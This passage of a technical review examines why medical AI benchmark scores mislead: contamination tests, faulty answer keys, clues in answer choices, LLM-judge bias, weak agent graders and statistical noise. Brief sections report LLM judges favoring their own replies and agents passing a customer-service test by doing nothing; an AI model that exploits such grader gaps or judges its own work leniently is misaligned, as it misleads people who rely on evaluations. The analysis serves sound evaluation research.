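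A test based on the order of the questions held up better. People usually copy a benchmark as a file with its questions in a fixed order, and a model trained on that file may learn which question follows which. The test compares the probability a model gives the whole benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives the benchmark in each of 10,000 random orders. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, another medical image benchmark, all five models tested gave the published order an unusually high probability, while BLIP-2 didn't. But this test also needs a control. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, BLIP-2 favored the published order too, probably because questions about the same slide are next to each other and help predict one another.

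### Comparing scores on old and new items

Comparing a model's scores on original items with its scores on new or rewritten ones requires access only to the model's answers. It is also the only one of these approaches that estimates how much the original scores are inflated, as the comparison of GSM8K with GSM1k did.

The new items must be as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to guarantee in medicine. If a rewritten vignette makes the patient pregnant, the correct treatment may change, and a lower score could then reflect a wrong answer key. The comparison can also miss contamination that raises scores equally on old and new items, as Olmo 3's training on MuSR duplicates did.

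### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues compared those statistics with Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which relies on the fact that a model usually predicts a text better when given a similar one first. Given one arithmetic problem from GSM8K, a model that was not trained on the benchmark picks up the style and predicts the next problem more confidently. A model trained on GSM8K has already learned the style, so the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of the memorized text.

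For each item $x$, CoDeC computes the average log-probability of its tokens. It then places another randomly chosen item from the same benchmark in front and computes the average again. The difference, $\Delta(x)$, is negative when the example lowers the model's confidence. The contamination score is the share of items for which that happens:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

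Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%. Further training four models on chosen datasets raised their CoDeC scores for those datasets above 90% every time. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

A high CoDeC score doesn't prove that the test itself leaked. Training a model on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, also produced high scores on MMLU questions that the model hadn't seen. This could be useful, because CoDeC might detect the narrow familiarity that Olmo 3 gained on MuSR, but it makes it harder to establish whether a developer trained on the test questions. Middling scores are also hard to interpret, because a varied dataset can score near 50% without any contamination.

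### How the methods did in an audit

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert tested CoDeC and two other methods on models whose training data they knew. They reported in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (June 2026) that only 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

The other two methods are forms of dataset inference, which combines many weak statistics based on the probabilities a model assigns to text. LLM Dataset Inference checks whether these statistics show stronger signs of training on a suspect set than on a comparison set known to be absent from the training data. When no such comparison set exists, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write imitation texts and uses those instead. Both methods report contamination when the p-value is below 0.1, so even a perfectly calibrated test would wrongly flag about one in ten clean models.

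LLM Dataset Inference fails when the two sets it compares differ in anything besides exposure, a problem known as distribution shift. Benchmarks usually come with a training portion, which developers may legitimately use, and a separate test portion, which an auditor might use as the comparison set. When Zarzecki and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, the method flagged MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, as training data at all three model sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. This probably happened because the two portions differed slightly in difficulty or style.

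Post-Hoc Dataset Inference needs more text than a benchmark contains. With 2,000 documents per dataset, its imitations were so poor that a program could tell them from real text without using the audited model, and this difference hid any trace of memorization. The method got 12 of 32 verdicts right, fewer than the 16 expected by chance. With imitations from a generator trained on nearly the full datasets, it got 23 right. MedQA's test set is smaller than even the 2,000-document samples.

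CoDeC gave similar scores to the training and test portions of the same source, even when the model had trained on only one of them. Zawalski and colleagues measured its AUC of 99.9% on an easier task, distinguishing training data from unrelated, newer datasets. An auditor usually needs to tell whether a model trained legitimately on the training portion or cheated by training on the test portion.

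The audit also covered seven medical models that had trained on the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA. LLM Dataset Inference detected this for four models on MedMCQA and for none on MedQA. It never wrongly flagged a test portion, so 18 of its 28 verdicts were right, compared with 11 for CoDeC and 14 for always answering "not trained". A clean result on MedQA from either method is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it. Zarzecki and colleagues tested models of up to 27 billion parameters and used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results.

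### Recreating the question from its answers

Nananukul and Kejriwal tried a different test on twelve current models. They showed the models only the answer choices from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and asked them to recreate each question. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether each recreated question tested the same knowledge as the original.

Qwen 3.7 Plus managed 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B managed 9.3%. Models also did better on the questions they could reconstruct. Their average accuracy was 88.4% on those and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. (The gap was 14.5 points when the models had to answer without seeing the choices.)

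If a successful reconstruction meant that the model had seen the question, and if having seen it explained the whole gap, the reconstruction rate would be $c$ and the gap would be $g$. For the two strongest models, a quarter of 7.4 points gives roughly two points of inflation. Using each model's own gap gives slightly less:

| Model | Questions reconstructed (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Implied inflation (points) |
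|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9 | 93.2 | 88.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1 | 92.3 | 88.0 | 0.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5 | 87.2 | 75.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 74.5 | 61.6 | 1.2 |

Most correct answers were to questions the model couldn't reconstruct. Qwen 3.7 Plus answered almost 90% of the questions correctly, but it both reconstructed and correctly answered only 25.2%. Memorization doesn't seem to explain why larger models score higher, either. The questions that only the larger model in a pair answered correctly were 6.5 points harder for it to reconstruct than its average question.

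Even two points may be too much, because a model can often work out a question from distinctive choices. Suppose the options are naloxone, flumazenil, atropine and acetylcysteine. Anyone who has studied pharmacology would infer that the question is about the antidote to some poisoning, and would guess the right poison about one time in four. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 could be inferred from the choices and textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The check for distinctive details is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt had told the models reconstructing the questions not to invent patient details.

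Another problem is that some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. When the researchers compared different models on the same question, the link between reconstruction and accuracy nearly disappeared (the odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no link, and $p = 0.43$). The 7.4-point gap may therefore come mostly from differences between questions, in which case $g$ is close to zero.

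The estimate could also be too low. A model may have trained on a question and still fail to recreate it from four common diagnoses. Such questions would count as unfamiliar and raise the baseline accuracy. A model that had seen every question would show no gap between the two groups, however much its score was inflated.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran a completion test on 180 questions. Naming the benchmark in the prompt didn't help the models finish the questions. The average ROUGE-L was 22.4 out of 100 with the name and 22.3 without it. Only 10 of 2,160 completions were nearly verbatim with the name, and 4 without it. The models can't recite these benchmarks, though they may still remember some answers. The most useful missing number is how often the same models can reconstruct newly written questions, which would show how much of the 26.8% is inference.

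### Scores after the training cutoff

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like stronger evidence of contamination. The benchmark has 2,756 cases that people posted in online medical communities from 2023 onward, and it scores a model's free-text advice against a checklist based on a doctor's reply. Of 38 models, 32 (84%) scored lower on cases posted after their training cutoff, or after their release date if no cutoff was published. The largest drop was 3.99 points, for Kimi K2.

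The team compared each model's score on the later cases with its score on the full set, which includes those cases. This understates the difference between old and new cases. If a share $s$ of the cases came after the cutoff, and the model scored $B$ on the earlier cases and $A$ on the later ones, then

$$\text{drop} = \big[(1-s)B + sA\big] - A = (1-s)(B-A)$$

If half the cases came after Kimi K2's cutoff, its score fell by about 8 points between the earlier and the later cases.

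The count of 32 out of 38 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models answered largely the same cases. If the recent cases were harder, nearly every model would do worse on them. Yan and colleagues didn't match old and new cases for difficulty. The mix of specialties, websites and languages could also have changed over time, and scores differ between specialties. Average scores fell on cases posted after January 2025. Because the models have different training cutoffs, that decline fits a change in the cases at least as well as it fits contamination.

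Newer medical knowledge could also explain part of the drop. To test this, Yan and colleagues ran six models on cases from January 2026, with and without retrieved medical references. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Baichuan M3 | 25.6 | 24.5 | 25.2 |
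| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.0 | 23.2 | 24.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

References helped every model and fully reversed Qwen3-14B's drop. But the team didn't test references on old cases, where they might have helped just as much. The smaller models may have lacked older medical knowledge as well as recent findings. In a separate analysis of each model's 100 worst answers, GPT-4.1 attributed 0% to 17% to missing or outdated knowledge and 35% to 48% to failure to account for the patient's details. That analysis didn't separate out the recent cases, so it can't establish what caused the drop, but it offers little evidence that new medical discoveries were responsible.

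Contamination probably played some part, since the older discussions were on public websites, but memorized text is unlikely to have had a large effect. A typical forum thread presumably appears only a few times in the training data, and in the experiments on MATH, training on ten copies of a test barely helped small models write out full solutions. However, larger models memorize more, and a model needs only the gist of a doctor's advice to earn points on a checklist.

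Yan and colleagues say their results confirm "pervasive data contamination risks", but the drop has three possible causes, so it can't confirm that contamination is one of them. The benchmark could support a better test because the models tested on it have such different cutoffs. A case from mid-2024 came after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023 but before Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff of January 2025. If contamination matters, Gemini's lead over GPT-4o should be larger on cases from between the two cutoffs than on cases that are new to both models. Both models would answer the same cases, so a general rise in difficulty would be less likely to distort the result. Gemini would still have more recent medical knowledge, but researchers could reduce that advantage by using only cases whose correct advice hasn't changed for years.

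## Wrong answer keys, answer-format clues and weak graders

Even if no model has seen a benchmark before, faults in its answer key, answer choices or grading can push scores up or down.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose a share $e$ of a benchmark's items is faulty. If a model matches the key on a share $a$ of the sound items and a share $m$ of the faulty ones, its score is

$$(1-e)\,a + e\,m = a - e\,(a-m)$$

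When a model correctly answers items whose keys are wrong, $m$ is close to zero and those items lower its score. But $m$ can be as high as $a$ if the model has memorized the key, including its mistakes. The faulty items then don't lower its score, so it can outscore a model that gives more correct answers.

The best-known audit covers MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. Some are unclear, some have no right option or several, and some have a wrong key. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, including 33 with a wrong key. Many mistakes probably arose in copying. In college chemistry, for example, part of a long question sometimes became option A, and option D was lost.

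These faults lowered the top scores. Ten leading models of the time scored 55% to 60% on all virology questions, but 86% to 93% on the sound ones. The ranking also changed, but only 43 sound questions remained, so the changes mean less than they seem to. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to a shared first place, but a single question separated first place from fifth. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43% on the sound questions. Bad questions can't explain this drop, because at least 84% of the subject's questions would have to be faulty to produce it.

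In law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues see this as possible evidence that the models had memorized the mistakes. The law results have another possible explanation. One complaint about the faulty law questions is that they don't state which country's law applies, and a model that assumed American law, as the question writers did, would still match the key.

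MedQA has fewer faults. Google had at least three American physicians answer each question in the test set and check the answer key. According to *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong key, and 0.7% had more than one right answer. A model that always gave the medically correct answer would therefore score about 97%. The best models already score 95% or 96%, which leaves little room to measure real improvement.

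Yet dropping the questions that the physicians faulted raised the score of Google's own model only from 91.1% to 91.8%, so the model must have matched the key on roughly 80% of them. It may have memorized some of those answers. It may also have answered some questions without the missing figures, since a good description of the symptoms often makes the diagnosis clear.

Other medical benchmarks also contain broken questions and wrong answer keys. A physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found a dental question about blade angles whose options were just the letters A, B, C and D, with no text. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the answer key for one question in the MedExQA benchmark names the wrong nerve for chewing.

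Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for faults in the questions that every model missed. Their twelve main models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. One PubMedQA item asks whether the Barthel index, a score for everyday abilities, is an adequate measure of stroke outcome on its own. The answer key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

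Claude Opus 5.5 then checked 612 answer keys, and a second review looked for reasons each key might be right. After that review, the model still flagged 65 of the 107 questions, and 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed. Only 22 of these 125 questions had a plainly wrong key, and most of the others were ambiguous or had a second defensible answer. Removing all 125 raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking.

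This audit would probably miss errors in the answer key that the models have memorized. It covered only 60 of the 1,448 questions on which all twelve models matched the key. It found no faults in those 60, but that is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%, or about 70 of the 1,448. The auditor is also a language model and may have memorized the same errors.

Answer keys can be much worse when a language model helps to write them. MedCalc-Bench gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a medical score, such as one that estimates the risk of bleeding. To produce the key, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values from the notes and scripts calculated the answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to recompute each of the 1,047 test answers five times, and found that at least 27% of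 the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. In one case GPT-4 had apparently mistaken hemoglobin for albumin, and in another a script had counted part of a coma score twice. When physicians reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases, they agreed with the new answer in 74% and with the original in 20%.

Four leading models scored 63% to 69% with the original answer key and 16 to 23 points higher with the new one. The true gap could be smaller, because the other models may share some of Gemini's mistakes. The comparison also excludes 160 cases where Gemini's five runs disagreed.

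A bad answer key does further damage when developers train models on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the new ones. On the cases physicians had worked out themselves, the first copy scored 38.4% and the second 51.9%.

### What the answer choices are worth

Random guessing on four-choice questions gets a quarter of them right on average. A model with a little relevant knowledge can do better by eliminating wrong choices, as with the question about the man who traveled to Cancun.

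Models can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly from the choices alone. Pokrywka and colleagues give an example from a Polish exam, in which a question shows a head scan and asks which statement about the injury is false. Four of the five statements describe bleeding between the skull and the outer membrane of the brain, and the fifth describes bleeding from veins beneath that membrane. Anyone who knows the difference can pick the odd one out without seeing the scan. When the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the choices from their questions without images, it chose correctly 42.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

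Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave twelve models the same 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets with and without the answer choices. Without the choices, the models wrote free-text answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each one matched the correct option. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% with the choices to 50.9% without them. The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the models. The last two columns, calculated from the published totals, give the average number of tokens per question, counting both the prompt and the reply.

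| Model | With choices | Without choices | Drop (points) | Tokens with choices | Tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 1,600 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 2,600 | 1,950 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 1,700 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 5,700 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 1,600 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 1,800 | 210 |

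Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score

$$50.9 + \frac{49.1}{4} \approx 63.2$$

percent with the choices. That accounts for about 12 of the 31 points and leaves 19 for everything else.

Some of those 19 points must come from questions that make little sense without their answer choices. One MedMCQA item asks only for "the true statement" about a certain milk tooth, so many different answers would be correct. Accuracy fell by 35.6 points on MedMCQA but by 28.7 on MedQA, where a patient's case usually narrows down the answer.

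Strict grading probably explains less. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 49, including all 25 rejections. Because the sample is small, up to about 11% of all rejections could still be wrong, which would account for five or six points. The veterinarian also checked the verdicts against the key, so both the judge and the reviewer would mark a sensible treatment wrong if it differed from the keyed one.

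The models may also have reasoned less in the second test. The three with the largest drops also had the largest proportional falls in tokens. MedGemma 27B used only about 180 tokens per question without the choices, so it can hardly have reasoned at length. The token counts include the prompts, which may also have differed in length, so they don't measure reasoning alone. Still, they cast doubt on the idea that the two MedGemma models had the largest drops because medical training makes models depend more on the choices. On MedBullets alone, MedGemma 4B's drop was exactly average.

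The answer choices clearly raise scores, but the clues in them probably add well under 31 points. A fairer test would hold the amount of reasoning constant and use only questions that doctors consider answerable without the choices.

### None of the other answers

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models scored 81% to 96% on the original versions of those 68 questions. On the altered versions, their scores fell by between 8.8 percentage points (DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model) and 38.2 percentage points (Llama 3.3 70B).

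The team argues that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. However, changing the answer options also changes the task. Exam candidates learn to pick the best of several imperfect options, and a model that does the same may choose a passable treatment over "none". The study had no human participants, so it's unclear how much doctors' scores would fall. The original scores probably overstate the models' ability, and the altered scores may understate it.

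Newer models handle this better. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) removed the right answer from 100 MedQA questions and found that four models chose a wrong option in 6% to 18% of cases. This test was easier than the earlier study's, because the prompt warned that the answer might not be listed. Some of the "wrong" choices may also be defensible, because Afrasyab's program altered every question automatically. In the earlier study, the clinician rejected 32 of 100 altered questions.

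### Image questions without the image

If a model can answer questions about an X-ray without seeing it, the test may not measure the ability to read X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images, and didn't tell the models they were missing. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy, and more on the medical benchmarks than on the general ones. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, also reports that leading models often guess correctly without the images.

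Those percentages include lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on four-option questions with the images and 45% without them, it keeps three quarters of its accuracy, but random guessing alone would score 25%.

In a second, more convincing experiment, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading image model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It could only have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answers. Keeping the test questions private doesn't stop a model from exploiting such patterns if the public training questions share them.

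Current models use images, at least when a question requires them. On the Polish exam questions that depend mainly on the image, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.3% without the image and 73.6% with it. On the other image questions, adding the image raised its score by only 3.4 points. A benchmark with many questions where the image adds this little makes a model look better at reading images than it is.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

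Free-text answers remove the clues in the choices but make grading harder. HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, uses rubrics. Physicians write criteria for each conversation and assign points to them, with negative points for harmful content. An LLM judge then decides whether the model's reply meets each criterion. The score is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}$$

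where $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending the patient to hospital, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A reply that recommends both the hospital and the antibiotics earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%. If the judge overlooks the antibiotics, the score jumps to 67%.

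Judges tend to favor longer answers, answers in certain positions, and answers from themselves or from models by the same company. Afrasyab tested the last of these biases. He cut off the second half of the user's final message in 50 HealthBench conversations, so a careful model should notice the gap and either ask a question or express uncertainty. Four models replied, and the same four then judged all the replies. The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge considered appropriate.

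| Replies by | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Claude Opus 4.8 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, 14% of its own replies counted as overconfident, and it ranked second. With the other three judges, the figure was 30%, and it ranked third. Part of the difference is because GPT-5.5 judges every model leniently. After correcting for that, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 still favored its own replies by about 10 points, though for this one model the result could be due to chance.

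Judges can also agree with one another and still be wrong, so researchers compare them with clinicians. Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two graders who both approve most replies will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula that Golchin and Surdeanu use in their contamination quiz. On a sample of 50 replies, GPT-5.5 approved 84% and the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. They agreed on 64% of the replies. Luck alone would produce 51.4% agreement, so

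$$\kappa = \frac{0.64 - 0.514}{1 - 0.514} \approx 0.26$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. All four judges were more lenient than this clinician. Even when all four approved a reply, the clinician rejected it about a quarter of the time.

The other clinician approved 70% of the replies, however, and the two clinicians agreed only moderately (kappa 0.47), so no judge could match both closely. Many of the shortened messages were also poor test items, because 14 of the 33 different messages in the sample were still answerable after the cut. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of judge matters, but weaker evidence about how unsafe the models are.

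Some validation studies report a correlation with experts instead of kappa. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, warn that correlation isn't the same as agreement. A judge that gave every reply 10 points too many would correlate perfectly with the experts and still inflate every score. Grades labelled as human can also come from a model. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), GPT-4.1 assigned the "Clinician ground truth" grades for HealthBench using clinicians' rubrics.

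### Agents that pass without doing the work

An agent works through a task, such as changing an airline booking, in many steps, and a program usually checks the result. In 2025 Zhu, Jin and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of ways tests of agents go wrong. Its two most important requirements are that an agent should need the skill being tested to complete the task, and that it should pass only if it has completed the task.

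An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The grader compares the booking database at the end of each task with the correct version. In some tasks the customer wants something that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that does nothing passes. The grader also needed to check that the agent had told the customer no.

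Software tests have similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified fails some correct fixes. It also passes some incomplete ones, because its hidden tests don't cover everything a fix should do. Zhu and colleagues estimate that faults in agent benchmarks can overstate or understate results by up to 100% in relative terms. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

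## Sampling error and selective reporting

Simple formulas show how far luck can move a score, and how much a developer gains by publishing only the best of several results.

### The margin of error on a score

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share $p$ of all questions of some kind, and a benchmark contains $n$ of them, drawn at random. Each question scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The variance of one question's score, meaning its average squared distance from $p$, is

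$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$. The standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. Because $p$ is unknown, researchers calculate the standard error from the observed score. A score of 88% on 303 MedBullets questions has a standard error of 1.87 points and a margin of about 3.7 points either way. A score of 94.7% on MedQA's 1,273 questions has a standard error of 0.63 points and a margin of about 1.2. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

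The table converts the scores of the four leading models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study back into numbers of correct answers.

| Model | MedQA (1,273) | MedMCQA (1,000) | PubMedQA (500) | MedBullets (303) | Total (3,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 1,205 | 838 | 408 | 266 | 2,717 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,205 | 838 | 390 | 270 | 2,703 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,202 | 824 | 380 | 265 | 2,671 |
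| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1,196 | 818 | 389 | 268 | 2,671 |

On MedBullets, the best of the four models scored five questions higher than the worst, but the margin of error is about 11 questions. On MedQA, the difference is nine questions and the margin of error about 16. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the four models' intervals overlap on every benchmark, and conclude that the data are not enough to distinguish the models.

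### Comparing two models on the same questions

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a crude test of whether their scores differ. If the models are tested on separate sets of questions and their scores have equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score. A gap of 1.41 times the margin of error is then significant, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches twice the margin.

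Two models on the same benchmark also face the same hard questions, and a comparison of separate intervals throws that information away. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference question by question. If $b$ is the number of questions that only the first model got right, and $c$ the number that only the second did, the difference in scores is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

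$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one model beats another by ten questions on MedBullets, or 3.3 points. If it won 20 of the 30 questions that only one of them got right, the margin of error on the difference is 3.5 points, and the lead could be luck. If it won 12 of 14 such questions, the margin is 2.4 points, and the lead is significant. The published scores would be identical in both cases. A paired test can therefore reliably order two systems whose confidence intervals overlap, as *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out.

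Pairing can't rank the four leaders on MedBullets, though. Even if the best and worst of them differed on only five questions and the best answered all five correctly, two equally good models would split five questions that unevenly one time in 16. On MedQA, an exact paired test would put Qwen 3.7 Plus ahead of DeepSeek V4 Flash only if they differed on at most 17 questions, which would require DeepSeek to miss at least 64 of the 68 questions that Qwen missed.

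The result is slightly different on the pooled benchmarks, where Qwen is probably ahead of both DeepSeek models. It leads each by 1.5 points across all 3,076 questions, and a gap of 1.1 points would be significant by a rule of thumb from Wang (2025). In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually about as large as the standard error of one model's score. But 28 of Qwen's 46 extra correct answers over DeepSeek V4 Pro come from PubMedQA, the benchmark with the most debatable answer key.

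A leaderboard involves many such comparisons, and testing each at the 5% level will find some differences that aren't real. After correcting for this, *evalci* (2026) found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models in one public comparison weren't statistically significant. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) therefore recommends publishing a range of ranks for each model, such as second to fifth, instead of an interval around its score.

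### Related questions and repeated answers

The standard error formula assumes independent questions, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or one pathology slide. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. For clusters of $m$ questions each, whose scores have a correlation of $\rho$ within a cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

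If the correlation within clusters is perfect, each cluster counts as one question. Miller measured the effect on Anthropic's models, using a version of the calculation that doesn't require clusters of equal size. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the simple one. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it was three times the simple one.

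Several answers by the same model to one question also form a cluster. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) examined coding models that attempted 99 problems five times each. Treating each model's 495 attempts as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. Correct paired comparisons found no clear difference between the models in 12 of 15 neighboring pairs on the leaderboard, including those within the top three.

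Repeated answers do help if researchers average them for each question first. With $K$ answers per question, Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies between questions, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of its answers to a fixed question. Sampling more answers per question shrinks only the $\sigma^2/K$ term. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

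Error bars based only on repeated runs leave out $\operatorname{Var}(x)$. They show how much the score would change if the same model were run on the same tasks again, which is useful when those particular tasks are what matters, as with a set of famous open problems. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with 100 tasks, reports these intervals for comparison with other benchmarks, but its headline intervals show how much the score would change with different tasks.

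Averaging each model's score over repeated answers helps most in paired comparisons. Similar models tend to do badly on the same questions, so pairing removes much of the variation caused by question difficulty and leaves mainly the noise in the models' answers. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 coding problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing reduces the required gap to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

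Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap. That calculation assumes no noise in the answers. With one sampled answer per question and the other assumptions unchanged, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions. Scores near 95% vary less, so by Wang's rule MedQA could detect a gap of about 1.8 points with the same 80% chance. That is far larger than the 0.7-point gap between the four leaders.

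In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using Miller's basic interval for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, because it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that would put this model's true accuracy between 84% and 100%. The correction matters much less for MedBullets, where it lowers both ends of Qwen's interval by about half a percentage point.

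### Publishing the best of several results

All these formulas describe a score that the developer would have published whatever it turned out to be. Suppose instead that a developer tests $N$ equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. The expected excess over their true ability is

$$e_N \times SE, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

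where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ the share of it that lies below $x$. The multiplier $e_N$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from that curve. The last two columns use the standard errors from the start of this section.

| Variants tested | Excess in standard errors | MedBullets (points) | MedQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
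| 10 | 1.54 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.2 | 1.4 |

These figures are upper estimates, because an easy set of questions raises the scores of all variants tested on it. If the correlation between the errors in their scores is $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. Wang's rule of thumb corresponds to a correlation of one half, so picking the best of ten variants would add about 2.0 points on MedBullets. It would add less if the variants were nearly identical.

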